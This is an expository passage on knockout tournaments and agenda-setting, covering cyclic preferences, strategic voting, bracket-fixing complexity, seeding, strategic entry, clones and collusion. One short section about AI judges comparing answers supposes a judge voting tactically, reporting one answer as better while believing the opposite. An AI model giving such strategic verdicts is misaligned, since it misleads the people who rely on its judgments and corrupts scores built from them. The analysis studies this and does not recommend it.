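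Voters may have reasons to care about how they vote as well as the result. A legislator in voter 3's position would have to vote publicly against the policy their supporters like best. Miller cites work by Denzau, Riker and Shepsle on how this can make strategic voting unwise for members seeking re-election.

Finally, votes that match preferences do not prove that the voters are naive. Miller cites David Austen-Smith's finding that naive and forward-looking voting can coincide when members also choose strategically what to propose. For example, if only A, B and D enter, in that order, voters who look ahead have no reason to vote against the option they prefer in any match.

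### One judge with cyclic preferences

A single judge can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone compares three flats on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these criteria. If the flats' rankings on the three criteria match the three voters' rankings of A, B and C in the first example, this person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The results about beats relations apply unchanged to such a judge, with the judge's preference in place of the majority's. But the judge can also make a plan and keep to it, which a committee without binding agreements cannot do. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). If A meets B and the winner meets C, the three ways of choosing can each give a different result.

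| Way of choosing | First match | Second match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks A over B | Picks C over A | C |
| Forward-looking | Picks B over A, expecting to give up A for C | Picks B over C | B |
| Plan-keeping, with a plan to end with A | Picks A over B | Keeps A, despite preferring C | A |

The plan-keeping judge avoids being led by the order, but in the second match, when only A and C remain, has to take the one they like less. Cyclic preferences also cannot identify a best plan, because all three results are available and for each one the judge prefers another. The judge must therefore choose a plan on some other basis. Once they have settled on A in advance, the comparisons no longer affect the result.

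Philosophers usually discuss these choices through the "money pump". Suppose the judge owns A, and a trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging a small fee each time. A naive judge accepts every offer and ends up with A again, three fees poorer. A forward-looking judge who knows the offers in advance sees that accepting B would lead back to A, so the judge stops at C after one fee. If the fee is small enough, the judge prefers this to keeping A.

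However, Wlodek Rabinowicz constructed a money pump that works even against a judge who looks ahead. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses backward induction to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Both arguments concern whether someone should have such preferences. An organiser facing a judge who already has them still needs to know how that judge chooses.

Economists have tried to identify such procedures from the choices people make. Apesteguia and Ballester's "A Characterization of Sequential Rationalizability" gives a testable condition for choices made by applying several pairwise relations in a fixed order, and compares this model with choice by game tree. Sean Horan's "Choice by Tournament" also treats pairwise elimination as a way for one person to choose.

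### When the matches are meant to find a correct answer

So far, each judge has wanted a preferred option to win. When engineers use a knockout to find the correct solution to a mathematics problem, the judge is asked to assess the answers and has much less reason to look ahead.

If a judge could assign each answer a probability of being correct, those probabilities would rank the answers, possibly with ties. Picking the likelier answer in every match would then select a top-ranked answer under any order. If the verdicts form a cycle, no such ranking fits them all, so at least one is mistaken. Backward induction would plan around every verdict as if it were correct, including the mistaken one. Comparing the answers again, or checking them another way, addresses the mistake directly.

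Looking ahead can still help if a later judge makes predictable mistakes. Suppose the first judge believes that answer C is correct with probability 0.5, A with 0.4 and D with 0.1. The winner of A against C will meet D before a second judge, who always prefers A to D but picks D over C nine times in ten, whether or not D is correct. Passing C on leads to a correct final answer with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. Passing A on raises this to 0.4, so the first judge should vote for A even though C seems more likely to be correct.

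An organiser who knew this would do better to replace the second judge. If the first judge decided both matches, C would win, and the chance of a correct answer would be 0.5. A language model that sees only the two answers it is comparing cannot plan around later opponents.

Strategic verdicts would also make the recorded results misleading. In this example, the first judge reports A as better than C while believing the opposite. Anyone calculating Elo scores from the match results would count this tactical vote as evidence that A was the better answer.

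## Theory: choosing a balanced bracket so that a given entrant wins

The organiser of a balanced bracket decides who meets whom in the first round and which winners meet after that. Suppose the organiser knows the whole beats relation and wants a particular option, the favourite, to win, whether it is strong or weak. The tournament fixing problem, as computer scientists call it, is to decide whether there is a balanced bracket that the favourite wins. They usually assume that the number of options is a power of two and that each match has one fixed result, as it does when judges are naive.

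Eight options can fill eight slots in 40,320 ways, but many of these lead to the same matches, because swapping the two sides of any match, along with everything that feeds into them, doesn't change the matches. A bracket for *n* options has *n* − 1 matches, so there are *n*!/2ⁿ⁻¹ different brackets. That gives 3 brackets for four options, 315 for eight and 638,512,875 for sixteen.

In the four-option committee of the earlier sections, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. These are its three brackets.

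| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, D beats C | A beats D | A |
| C beats A, B beats D | B beats C | B |
| A beats D, B beats C | A beats B | A |

A wins two of the brackets, B wins one, and C and D win none. In a linear sequence with naive judges, any of the four could win. C and D each beat only one option. That is enough for an option that enters a linear sequence last, but the winner of this bracket must beat two. In general, the favourite must beat at least log₂ *n* options, one for each round.

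The winner of a balanced bracket must come from the top cycle, so an organiser cannot use one to make an option win if it could not also win some linear sequence. When there is no Condorcet winner, the organiser always has some choice, because they can eliminate any option in the first round by pairing it with one that beats it. No option therefore wins every bracket, so at least two options can win, and the example shows that there may be only two.

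### Weak options and byes

The limit on C and D depends on which other options are in the field. If the field also includes four weak options, E, F, G and H, that lose to all of the original four, the organiser can design an eight-option bracket that reproduces any linear sequence of A, B, C and D. The first two options in the sequence meet in the first round, the third meets a weak option, and the winners of those two matches play each other. The fourth shares the other half of the bracket with the three remaining weak options.

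With the order A, B, C, D, for example, A beats B, C beats E, and C then beats A. D wins the other half of the bracket and beats C in the final, so D wins the tournament, as it did in the linear sequence. The same construction makes A, B or C win with other orders.

A bye, which lets an option skip a round, has the same effect as a match against a weak option. In *On Tournament Design*, Fried (2024) describes how the West Coast Conference used byes in its 2023 women's basketball tournament to reward regular-season results. Two teams needed two wins for the title, and four teams needed five.

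### How hard it is to find a winning bracket

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 2009 paper by Vu, Altman and Shoham, who left open how hard it is to solve. Aziz and colleagues proved in 2014 that it is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

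The organiser still does not need to try every bracket. For each group of two, four, eight and so on, the organiser can record which options could win a bracket of that group alone. An option *x* can win a group of eight if the group splits into two fours such that *x* can win one and some option that *x* beats can win the other. With sixteen options, this means checking fewer than half a million splits instead of 638 million brackets. *An Exercise in Tournament Design* (Gupta, Sridharan and Strulo, 2024) uses this method for a related problem.

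The fastest known methods take time roughly proportional to 2ⁿ for n options. This is manageable for 16 options but demanding for 32, which have about 600 million possible groups of 16. With 64 options, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible groups of 32, so these methods are impractical.

Computational hardness therefore doesn't prevent bracket manipulation in small fields. When engineers choose among eight AI answers, a computer can check all 315 brackets almost instantly. Finding out which answer beats which takes more work, up to 28 comparisons.

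NP-hardness describes the worst case. No known method is fast for every beats relation and every favourite, but an organiser needs a method that works for only one relation and one favourite. According to Wang and colleagues, the hard cases in the 2014 proof have a favourite that beats exactly log₂ *n* options, the minimum needed to win. With 1,024 options, such a favourite beats only ten and must meet all ten, each in a suitable round. Organisers with stronger favourites often have a much easier task. *Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments* (2016) uses data from real competitions to examine what NP-hardness means in practice.

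### When a winning bracket certainly exists

Some simple conditions guarantee that the favourite wins under at least one balanced bracket. Most of them require the favourite to be an uncovered option, also called a king. By Moulin's test, an uncovered option beats every other option either directly or by beating a third option that beats it.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved in 2010 that every king that beats at least *n*/2 options wins at least one balanced bracket. In the four-option example, A, B and C are kings, but only A and B beat two options, and only they can win.

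Her proof also shows how to build the bracket. Let *x* be the favourite. An option is a helper if *x* beats it and a threat if it beats *x*. The organiser sets the first round as follows.

1. Pair helpers with threats that they beat, in as many matches as possible.
2. Pair *x* with a helper that is still free.
3. Pair the remaining helpers with each other and the remaining threats with each other. If one of each is left over, they meet.

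*x* always has a free helper, because it has at most *n*/2 − 1 threats and at least *n*/2 helpers. After the round, *x* is still a king. Each threat that step 1 left unpaired would lose to some helper, and that helper must already have a match from step 1, since otherwise the organiser could have added a match between the two. Helpers win all their step 1 matches, so this one survives.

We also need *x* to beat at least half of the remaining players. When helpers play each other, half of them are eliminated, and *x* eliminates one more. But a helper that beats a threat survives without eliminating another helper, and counting the matches shows that this makes up for the loss. The organiser can therefore repeat this method in every round until *x* wins the final.

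The option that beats the most others can therefore always win some balanced bracket. Options beat (*n* − 1)/2 others on average, so with an even number of options the top one beats at least *n*/2. It is also a king, because any option that beat both it and everything it beats would beat more options than it does. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2018) shows that several other standard ways of picking the strongest option from a beats relation also pick one that can win a bracket. One of these picks the option that would win most often if the current winner kept meeting randomly drawn challengers.

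The requirement of *n*/2 wins cannot be relaxed for kings in general. Suppose *x* has three helpers and four threats in a field of eight. One helper beats all four threats, and the other two beat none. To win three matches, *x* must meet all three helpers, so its half contains two helpers and one threat, and the other half contains one helper and three threats. The strong helper has to be in the other half, because neither of the other helpers could reach the final from there. But then no entrant in *x*'s half can beat the threat there, so *x* cannot win.

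Another of Vassilevska Williams's results shows that a king with fewer helpers can still win if each threat loses to at least log₂ *n* of them. The same kind of recipe works because each round removes at most one of the helpers that beat a surviving threat (the one that *x* eliminates), while the number of rounds left also falls by one.

Kim and colleagues combine these conditions. They allow the organiser to divide a king's threats into three groups, any of which may be empty:

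- a group smaller than the number of helpers, with no further restriction
- threats that each lose to at least log₂ *n* helpers
- threats that each beat no more options than *x* does

If such a division exists, *x* can win, and the organiser can find the bracket quickly.

### Which cases remain hard

Two papers from 2026 further clarify which cases are easy and which are hard. Wang and colleagues show that the problem is tractable if only a few options beat the favourite, or if the favourite beats only a few. Here, "tractable" means that the running time grows as a fixed power of *n* when that small number is held constant, though it may grow extremely fast as the small number increases.

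In a field of *n* options, a favourite that beats fewer than log₂ *n* of them cannot win. If it beats *h* options and *h* is at least log₂ *n*, the field has at most 2ʰ options, and the organiser can use the exact method. The time then grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ʰ. For a favourite that beats ten options, this bound is about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, so the result has little practical use.

A favourite that loses to only a few options needs a more complicated method. Wang and colleagues prove that if the favourite loses to fewer than log₂ *n* options and can win some bracket, then it can win one in which every round eliminates at least one of those options until none remain. This greatly narrows the search for a winning bracket.

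The problem is also tractable when the options have a clear ranking and only a few match results go against it. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that some other restrictions on cycles leave the problem NP-hard. It is NP-hard even if ignoring a single match result would remove the favourite from every cycle, and even if there are no cycles among the favourite's helpers and none among its threats. In the second case, each group has a strict ranking, and the difficulty comes entirely from matches between the groups.

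For two such ranked groups, Liu and colleagues find a new guarantee that a king can win if each of its threats beats fewer than twice as many options as the king does. This holds even if the king beats less than half the field.

Liu and colleagues also correct a guarantee, published in 2015, that a king can win if its number of helpers plus the largest number of threats they could eliminate in one round is more than *n*/2. In their counterexample, a king in a field of eight has three helpers, which could eliminate three threats in one round. The total is six, which is more than four, but the king cannot win.

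The reason is similar to that in the previous eight-option example. The half without the favourite must contain one helper and three threats, and the helper has to beat two of those threats to reach the final. Only one helper beats two threats, the two weakest of the four. Any three threats include at least one of the two strongest, which beats that helper and the weaker threats. A favourite may therefore be unable to win even if its helpers could eliminate many threats at once, because all the helpers may be needed in later rounds.

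Organisers may also want particular matches to take place, such as games between old rivals that would attract viewers. Gupta and colleagues show that finding a bracket that includes all of these matches is NP-hard in general, but tractable when only a fixed number of results go against a ranking of the players. Even with no upsets, when the top-ranked player wins every bracket, the organiser still has to keep both rivals in the competition until they can meet.

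### Randomly generated results

The guarantees so far depend on which options beat which. Researchers have also studied how often an organiser would have a choice of winner if those results were random. In the simplest model, the options have a true ranking, and the lower-ranked option wins each match with the same small probability *p*. The organiser sees the results for all pairs before choosing the bracket.

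According to Kim and colleagues, Vassilevska Williams showed in 2010 that in large fields every option, even the weakest, very probably has a winning bracket if *p* is at least on the order of √(ln *n*/*n*). Kim and colleagues lower this threshold to the order of ln *n*/*n*, which falls much faster as the field grows.

The proof shows how the organiser could make the weakest option win. The weakest option very probably happens to beat at least one strong option that can win a bracket containing most of the stronger half of the field. The organiser puts that strong option in one half of the draw and the weakest option in the other, with mostly weak rivals and some other strong options that it also beats. Those strong options eliminate the rivals that would beat it, and it then beats the first strong option in the final.

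No threshold of a lower order would work, because the weakest option must beat log₂ *n* opponents to win, and with a chance *p* of beating each opponent it can be expected to beat only *p*(*n* − 1) of the whole field. For that expected number to reach log₂ *n*, *p* must be at least about 43 percent in a field of eight, 5.5 percent in a field of 128, and 1 percent in a field of 1,024. An organiser who knows all the results therefore has more scope to make a very weak option win in a large field.

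The theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary sports draws, such as a field of 128 players, because its proof requires *p* to be at least 64 ln *n*/*n*. That minimum is 43 percent for 1,024 options, and for 512 or fewer it is more than half, which the model does not allow. The true threshold may be much lower.

### What seeding rules change

Many sports give their highest-rated players numbers called seeds and use them to restrict the draw. Usually, seeds 1 and 2 cannot meet before the final, seeds 1 to 4 cannot meet before the semifinals, and so on. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) gives the example of men's professional tennis tournaments with 32 players, eight of them seeded.

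With eight players, two seeds reduce the number of possible brackets from 315 to 180, and four seeds reduce it to 48. Some draws, such as the World Snooker Championship's, also fix which seeds would meet in each later round, so the organiser can choose only which unseeded player each seed meets first. With four seeds and eight players, this rule would leave 24 brackets.

Whoever assigns the seeds may still influence who wins. In the four-option example, B wins only if A meets C and B meets D in the first round. If A and C are the top two seeds, or B and D are, the rules forbid that bracket and A always wins. With any other pair of top seeds, the organiser can choose whether A or B wins.

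Seeding can also prevent an option from winning even if it loses to only one other. Suppose *x* beats every option except *z*, and only *y* beats *z*. Without seeds, the organiser can have *y* eliminate *z* in the first round, after which no remaining option beats *x*. But if *y* and *z* are the top two seeds, they cannot meet before the final. Then *z* always reaches the final, where it would beat *x*.

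Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that when there are at least four seeds, a king that is one of the top two and beats all but one of the other players may still have no winning bracket. With only two seeds, a seeded king always has one if it beats at least *n*/2 + 1 players, one more than it needs without seeds.

With any number of seeds, the organiser can make the favourite win if each player that beats the favourite loses to at least *n*/2 of the players that the favourite beats. The organiser can then use the first round to eliminate everyone who beats the favourite, without breaking the seeding rules. This is much stronger than the conditions that suffice without seeds.

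In large random fields, however, seeding makes little difference to which players can be made to win. Manurangsi and Suksompong allow each pair of players its own odds, as long as neither player's chance of winning is below *p*. They prove that every player very probably has a winning bracket if *p* is at least 160 ln *n*/*n*, even when half the players are seeded. Their earlier result without seeds required *p* to be at least 80 ln *n*/*n*. As before, the constants are too large for the theorem to cover fields of ordinary size.

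The seeded problem is still NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. Manurangsi and Suksompong leave open the case of stricter rules, such as those in snooker.

### When the organiser knows only the odds

Organisers of real competitions rarely know all the results in advance. In the earlier example with uncertain results, X beats Y with probability 0.6, and each of them beats Z and W with probability 0.9. From these probabilities, the organiser can calculate each entrant's chance of winning under each bracket.

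| First round | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y, Z against W | 0.540 | 0.360 |
| X against Z, Y against W | 0.567 | 0.405 |
| X against W, Y against Z | 0.567 | 0.405 |

Keeping X and Y apart until the final helps both of them and hurts Z and W. The choice of bracket changes X's chance of winning by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 points for the order of a linear sequence. The organiser has much less influence with the balanced bracket here because X has to win two matches wherever it starts.

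*On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information* (Blažej, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of finding a bracket that gives the organiser's favourite at least a target probability of winning. If the target is 1, the favourite must win however the uncertain matches turn out. An organiser might want such a bracket if players could agree to throw some matches.

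The method handles a few uncertain matches by listing every way they could turn out. With three uncertain matches, there are eight possible sets of results. The organiser looks for a single bracket that the favourite wins under enough of these sets for their total probability to reach the target. There are 256 collections of these sets to consider, and with five uncertain matches there are more than four billion. The method is tractable in the technical sense if there are few uncertain matches and the certain results contain few upsets.

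This method works well when outcomes are predictable, but in many uses of AI judges every match could be uncertain. With eight options, though, an organiser who knows the odds can calculate the chosen entrant's chance of winning in all 315 brackets and pick the best one. Estimating the odds would take far more work than this calculation, because it would require repeated comparisons of each of the 28 pairs.

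### Protection through redundancy

In *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy*, Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi (2025) study the problem facing an honest organiser when someone may alter match results. They assume that a Condorcet winner exists but that nobody knows which option it is. In an ordinary knockout, a single false result can eliminate the Condorcet winner.

Their solution is to build a larger bracket in which each option starts from several places. If the strongest option is eliminated by a false result in one part of the bracket, it remains in others. They borrow the design from methods for sending messages over a line where an adversary can change some symbols. In those methods, the sender sees what arrived and can correct earlier errors. The arrangement of repeated options likewise allows the bracket to correct earlier false results.

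The strongest option is certain to win if no path from a starting place to the final contains more than *k* altered results. The larger bracket needs at most ⌈1.44 log₂ *n*⌉ + 3*k* rounds. As *k* grows, the share of altered results it can tolerate on each path approaches one third.

That protection can require many more matches, even for a small field. With eight options and *k* = 1, the formula allows up to eight rounds and 255 matches, including some in which an option meets itself, compared with seven matches in an ordinary knockout. Playing each of those seven matches as a best of three would also guard against one altered game on each path, with at most 21 games.

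Efremenko and colleagues object that repeating games changes what counts as a match, but their main argument is about the share of altered games that each method can tolerate. However long the series of games, the tolerated share on a path never exceeds 1/(2 log₂ *n*), which is one sixth for eight options and one twentieth for 1,024. Redundancy therefore has the advantage when someone can alter a substantial share of the results in a large competition.

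It does not protect against an organiser who chooses the bracket to favour one option. If nobody alters the results, a Condorcet winner wins under any bracket, and without a Condorcet winner the guarantee does not apply. Drawing the bracket at random, or fixing it before anyone knows the beats relation, takes the choice away from the organiser. In the four-option example, A wins with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 under a random draw. For larger fields, Manurangsi and Suksompong's exact method can calculate these probabilities, with or without seeds, by counting the brackets that each option wins.

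## Theory: what a producer or an organiser can gain

The results so far are for a fixed list of options. In practice, producers decide what goes on the list, and an option with no chance of winning can still change which option wins.

In the three-option cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the judges are naive and the order is A, B, C, then C wins. If A's producer withdraws A, only B and C remain, and B wins. A could not have won from the first position in the order, so its producer gains by withdrawing it if they prefer B to C, as voter 1 does.

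In a three-option cycle, one of the losers can always change the winner by withdrawing. One loser beats the winner head to head, so if the other loser withdraws, the original winner loses the only match left. This holds for any procedure that decides between two options by majority vote.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, prove a much broader result. They consider every procedure that picks an option whenever all voters rank it first among those entered. If no losing option can ever change the result of such a procedure by withdrawing from the full field, one voter must be a dictator whose first choice always wins. The proof in their 1998 draft starts with cases where all voters put the same three options at the top. In these cases the procedure must choose as if it followed a single group ranking, and Arrow's impossibility theorem shows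 that, under these conditions, the ranking must be one voter's own. The rest of the proof shows that the same voter dictates in every other case.

The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial procedure of this kind has such cases, but it does not show that they are common. For instance, a loser's withdrawal from a linear sequence has no effect when there is a Condorcet winner.

Which losers can change the result by withdrawing also depends on how the judges vote. With naive judges, a last entrant that loses cannot change the result by withdrawing, but an early entrant may have eliminated a rival that would otherwise have won. With forward-looking judges, Dutta and colleagues point out, neither of the first two entrants can change the result by withdrawing unless it would have won. The last entrant can do so even if it would have lost. In the order A, B, C, forward-looking judges choose B,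 but A wins if C withdraws.

### How far strategic entry widens the results

Suppose each producer most wants their own option to win. If judges are naive, strategic entry then adds no winners beyond those an organiser could already produce. If any member of the top cycle enters, only a member can win. If no member entered, any member could enter and win, so its producer would enter it.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2002) conclude in *Voting by successive elimination and strategic candidacy* that, when judges are forward-looking, strategic candidacy "slightly enlarges" the set of possible results and allows Pareto-dominated options to win.

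A producer can gain by staying out, as the four-option committee shows. A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. If all four enter and the judges are forward-looking, D cannot win under any order. Suppose the order is A, D, C, B, but B's producer stays out. C stands because it is last, D stands because it beats C, and A does not stand because it loses to C, so D wins. If B entered, A would win. A producer of B who prefers D to A therefore stays out, although every judge prefers B to D. If the producers of A and C also like D best after their own options, no producer gains by changing their own decision about whether to enter.

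The draft gives an exact condition. The option must head a ranked group, as in the Banks set, but an outsider may beat every member as long as it does not cover every member. Every qualifying option can reach every other option in at most three steps, compared with at most two for uncovered options.

One extra step can allow many more options to win. In Moulin's example with ten options, each option beats all those with higher numbers, except that 10 beats 1. With a fixed list, only 1, 2 and 10 can win. With strategic entry, all ten can. Each option from 3 to 9 heads a ranked group with 10, and no option covers 10, because only 10 beats 1. These wins depend on the producers' preferences. For 5 to win in this way, the producers of 2, 3 and 4 must all prefer 5 to 1 and stay out for that reason.

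### Entering copies

A producer can also add options, including copies of a rival's. In the three-option cycle with naive judges, C wins under the order A, B, C. B's producer can change the winner by entering a copy of C, called C′, at the start of the list.

| Order of entry | Matches | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B, C beats A | C |
| C′, A, B, C | C′ beats A, B beats C′, B beats C | B |

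The copy eliminates A, the only option that beats B, and then loses to B. It works equally well if it enters second, but not if it enters after B, because A has eliminated B by then. For a late entry, B's producer would do better with a copy of B, which beats C and so wins if it enters last.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) treats resistance to copies as protection against strategic nomination. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding copies of an option changes neither the chance that the option or one of its copies wins nor any other option's chance of winning. Composition consistency is stricter. Roughly, choosing first between groups of clones and then within the winning group must give the same result as choosing among all the options at once. Berker and colleagues show how to modify any rule that treats all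 options alike so that it meets this requirement.

A linear sequence with a fixed order does not treat all options alike, but its organiser can still give copies of an option a single place on the list. If C and C′ share a place, the order A, B, C elects one of them, just as it elected C before C′ was added. Near-copies are harder to handle because somebody has to decide how similar two options must be to share a place.

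Copies can also help when verdicts are partly random. If a judge flips a coin for every match in a balanced bracket, each place has the same chance of winning, so a producer's chance equals their share of the places. If eight producers enter one option each, each producer has a 12.5 percent chance. If one of them adds eight copies, they hold nine of sixteen places and their chance rises to 56 percent. In a linear sequence, the same rule holds only if the order is random, because the last entrant has a 50 percent chance.

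A better judge reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Suppose X has a 60 percent chance of beating Y. If Y's producer enters three copies of Y and the four options compete in a balanced bracket, X must win twice, and its chance falls to 36 percent. This assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the judge instead judges every copy of Y the same way, X still wins 60 percent of the time.

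### What knowledge is worth to an organiser

An organiser can help a favourite in a linear sequence by putting it last if the judges are naive and first if they look ahead. This requires no knowledge of which options beat which. An organiser who knows all of these pairwise results can also arrange the other options to help the favourite.

We can compare the two organisers in the four-option committee by supposing that the one without this knowledge orders the other three options at random.

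| Favourite | Naive judges, relation unknown | Naive judges, relation known | Forward-looking judges, relation unknown | Forward-looking judges, relation known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| B | 67% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| D | 33% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the judges are naive, knowing the relation makes no difference for A or C, since each wins from last place anyway. It matters much more for D, and when the judges look ahead, it matters much more for all three possible winners.

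### Choosing each pair after seeing the last result

An organiser who starts without this knowledge may be able to acquire it during the voting. Curello and Sinander study a chair who picks each pair after seeing how the committee voted on earlier ones. The committee must rank all the options, as a hiring committee might rank candidates in case some decline the job. Once votes have put X above Y and Y above Z, X is ranked above Z without a further vote.

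The chair can use this rule to avoid votes she would lose. Suppose she likes A best and C least, and the majority preferences form the three-option cycle. She first offers B against C, which B wins, and then A against B, which A wins. A now ranks above C without a vote, although C would have beaten A. The final ranking is A, B, C, as she wanted. If she had started with A against C, C would have won, and the final ranking would have gone against her on two of the three pairs.

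In general, the chair can run a linear sequence from her least favourite option to her favourite, give the winner first place, and repeat the process with the remaining options to fill each later place. Curello and Sinander show that this produces the same ranking as insertion sort, a standard sorting method. They call the method regret-free, meaning that even if the chair had known the beats relation, she could not have obtained another ranking that suited her better on some pairs and no worse on any.

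Even so, her favourite may not come first when another sequence would have put it there. Suppose the chair of the four-option committee prefers D, then A, B and C. Her sequence C, B, A, D elects A, and the full ranking is A, B, D, C. If she had offered D against C, C against A and A against B, she would have obtained D, C, A, B. That ranking suits her less well on two pairs, because it puts C above both A and B, so she has no regret in Curello and Sinander's sense. But a chair who cares only about first place would regret her choice. Knowing the beats relation therefore remains valuable in a knockout, where only first place counts.

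The method relies on history-invariance, which Curello and Sinander argue can be reasonable even for strategic voters ranking a whole list. A voter who votes insincerely never gets a ranking that is clearly better by their own preferences, and sometimes gets one that is clearly worse.

### Choosing proposals against voters who look ahead

When a knockout has to pick a single winner, forward-looking voters can resist an organiser who announces the whole order in advance, but they can do much less against one who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the same four-option committee under different labels.

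B is the current policy, and the organiser prefers D, then C, A and B. If she has to fix her list in advance, the best she can get is C. If she can choose as she goes and hold three votes, she gets D, even though every voter prefers B to D.

At each vote, the proposer puts forward her favourite among the options that beat the current policy. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, the working-paper version, explains the result by backward induction.

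| Vote | Final result if the proposal passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | D | C |
| C against A | D | C |
| D against C | D | C |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer D to C, so they support her proposal every time. If the organiser had committed to the order B, A, C, D, voters could have rejected C in the second vote, knowing that A would then beat D. Without that commitment, she would propose C again after the rejection, and C would beat A.

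A knockout does not allow this, because C would be out after one loss. The organiser can still make D win in this example, even if each option enters only once. She starts with D against B.

- If D wins, she enters A and then C. A would lose to C in the last match, whereas D would beat C, so the vote between D and A is really a choice between D and C. D wins.
- If B wins, she enters C and then A. B would lose to A, whereas C would beat A, so the vote between B and C is really a choice between A and C. C wins.

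The opening vote is therefore also a choice between D and C, and D wins by two to one. In the minutes, D would beat B, A and C in turn, even though every voter prefers B to D and a majority prefers A to D.

Ali and colleagues show that an organiser who can make repeated proposals gets her favourite policy from any starting point, given enough rounds of voting, if and only if the set of policies is manipulable. This means that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that she and a majority both prefer. When voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, this condition almost always holds with three or more issues. It also holds for any set of policies if she can add payments between voters, and under simple majority she then needs only three rounds. An organiser may therefore gain by combining separate issues, even ones already settled as she wants.

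These results assume a single proposer and a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite work on negotiations without a deadline, in which the organiser is severely limited because decisions can always be reopened. She does best with a moderate number of votes and has a reason to invent a deadline if none exists. When the set of policies is not manipulable, she may also do better by committing to a fixed list.

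Whoever sets the agenda may also gain from choosing the type of procedure. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that actual agendas in the US Congress are often not linear sequences. Allowing all the types of agenda in common parliamentary use increases the influence of agendas, even over strategic voters.

### When anyone can add an option

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, consider the opposite case, in which any voter can propose any option. The list of options is complete only when no voter would gain by adding another, given what others would add next. If forward-looking voters then decide by a linear sequence, the winner is always in the Banks set.

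D could win through strategic entry because only B's producer could enter B, and that producer preferred to stay out. Open proposals remove this problem because no single person can keep an option off the list.

Open proposals can even leave only one possible result. In one of Dutta and colleagues' examples, three legislators each want a project for their own district, and all the districts share the costs equally. Each legislator would rather fund all three projects than none. All eight possible packages are in the top cycle, and seven are uncovered. But if the status quo is to fund nothing, the only equilibrium result is to fund the two cheapest projects. The status quo enters last, so a package can win only if it beats the status quo, and the package of the two cheapest projects beats every other package that does.

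Open proposals give less protection if voters look ahead when they propose options but are naive in each match. Dutta and colleagues construct an example in which an option can win even though every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

### Thrown matches and random brackets

In sport, entrants can also change match results by losing on purpose. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) studies how much two entrants can raise their combined chance of winning the tournament by fixing the match between them.

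Two competitors who know the order may be able to raise their combined chance of winning from zero to one by colluding. In the three-option cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A meets B first and both play honestly, A wins and then loses to C. If A deliberately loses to B, B goes on to beat C. B might pay A for this, or they might belong to the same club.

With a random draw, each of the three has a one-third chance of skipping the first round, and whoever skips it wins. Any two of them therefore have a combined chance of winning of 2/3. By fixing their match, they can make one of them a Condorcet winner, which raises their combined chance to 1, a gain of 1/3.

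Under any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists, two entrants can sometimes raise their combined chance of winning by at least 1/3 by fixing their match. Suppose there are three entrants, and each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Their chances of winning add up to 1, so some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/3. That pair can raise it to 1 by fixing their match so that one of them beats both opponents. Schneider and colleagues prove that a random balanced bracket limits the gain to 1/3 in a field of any size.

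The proof compares brackets in which a fix might help with brackets in which it does not. Suppose J would beat I but considers losing on purpose. This fix can help only in a bracket where they meet and J would later lose to someone else. Let K be the last opponent on J's possible path to the title who would beat J. From each such bracket, we can make two others in which the fix does not help. If we swap I's part of the draw with K's, J loses to K before meeting I. If we instead swap J's part with K's, J would win any match with I and then the title, so losing on purpose gains nothing. Some further swaps ensure that no two original brackets produce the same new one. For every bracket in which the fix might help, there are therefore at least two in which it does not. The limit of 1/3 also applies when match results are uncertain.

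A random linear sequence gives less protection than a random bracket. Suppose X beats everyone except K, and K loses to everyone except X. In a sequence of eight, K can raise their combined chance of winning by 39 percentage points by losing to X on purpose. In a random bracket of eight, the gain is only 14 points, because K can meet X only in the first round. As the field grows, the gain approaches 50 points in the sequence and zero in the bracket.

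Playing every possible match and choosing the player with the most wins can be worse still. If nine players each win four matches, some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/9 of being chosen. If the winner of the match between those two had thrown it, the other would have been the sole leader.

Larger groups can gain more. Schneider and colleagues show that, for groups of up to *k* entrants, every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner allows a gain of at least (*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1) in some cases. This is 2/5 for three entrants and approaches 1/2 as the group grows. They did not find a rule that achieves these minimums. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) proposes a rule that keeps the gain for three entrants to at most 1/2.

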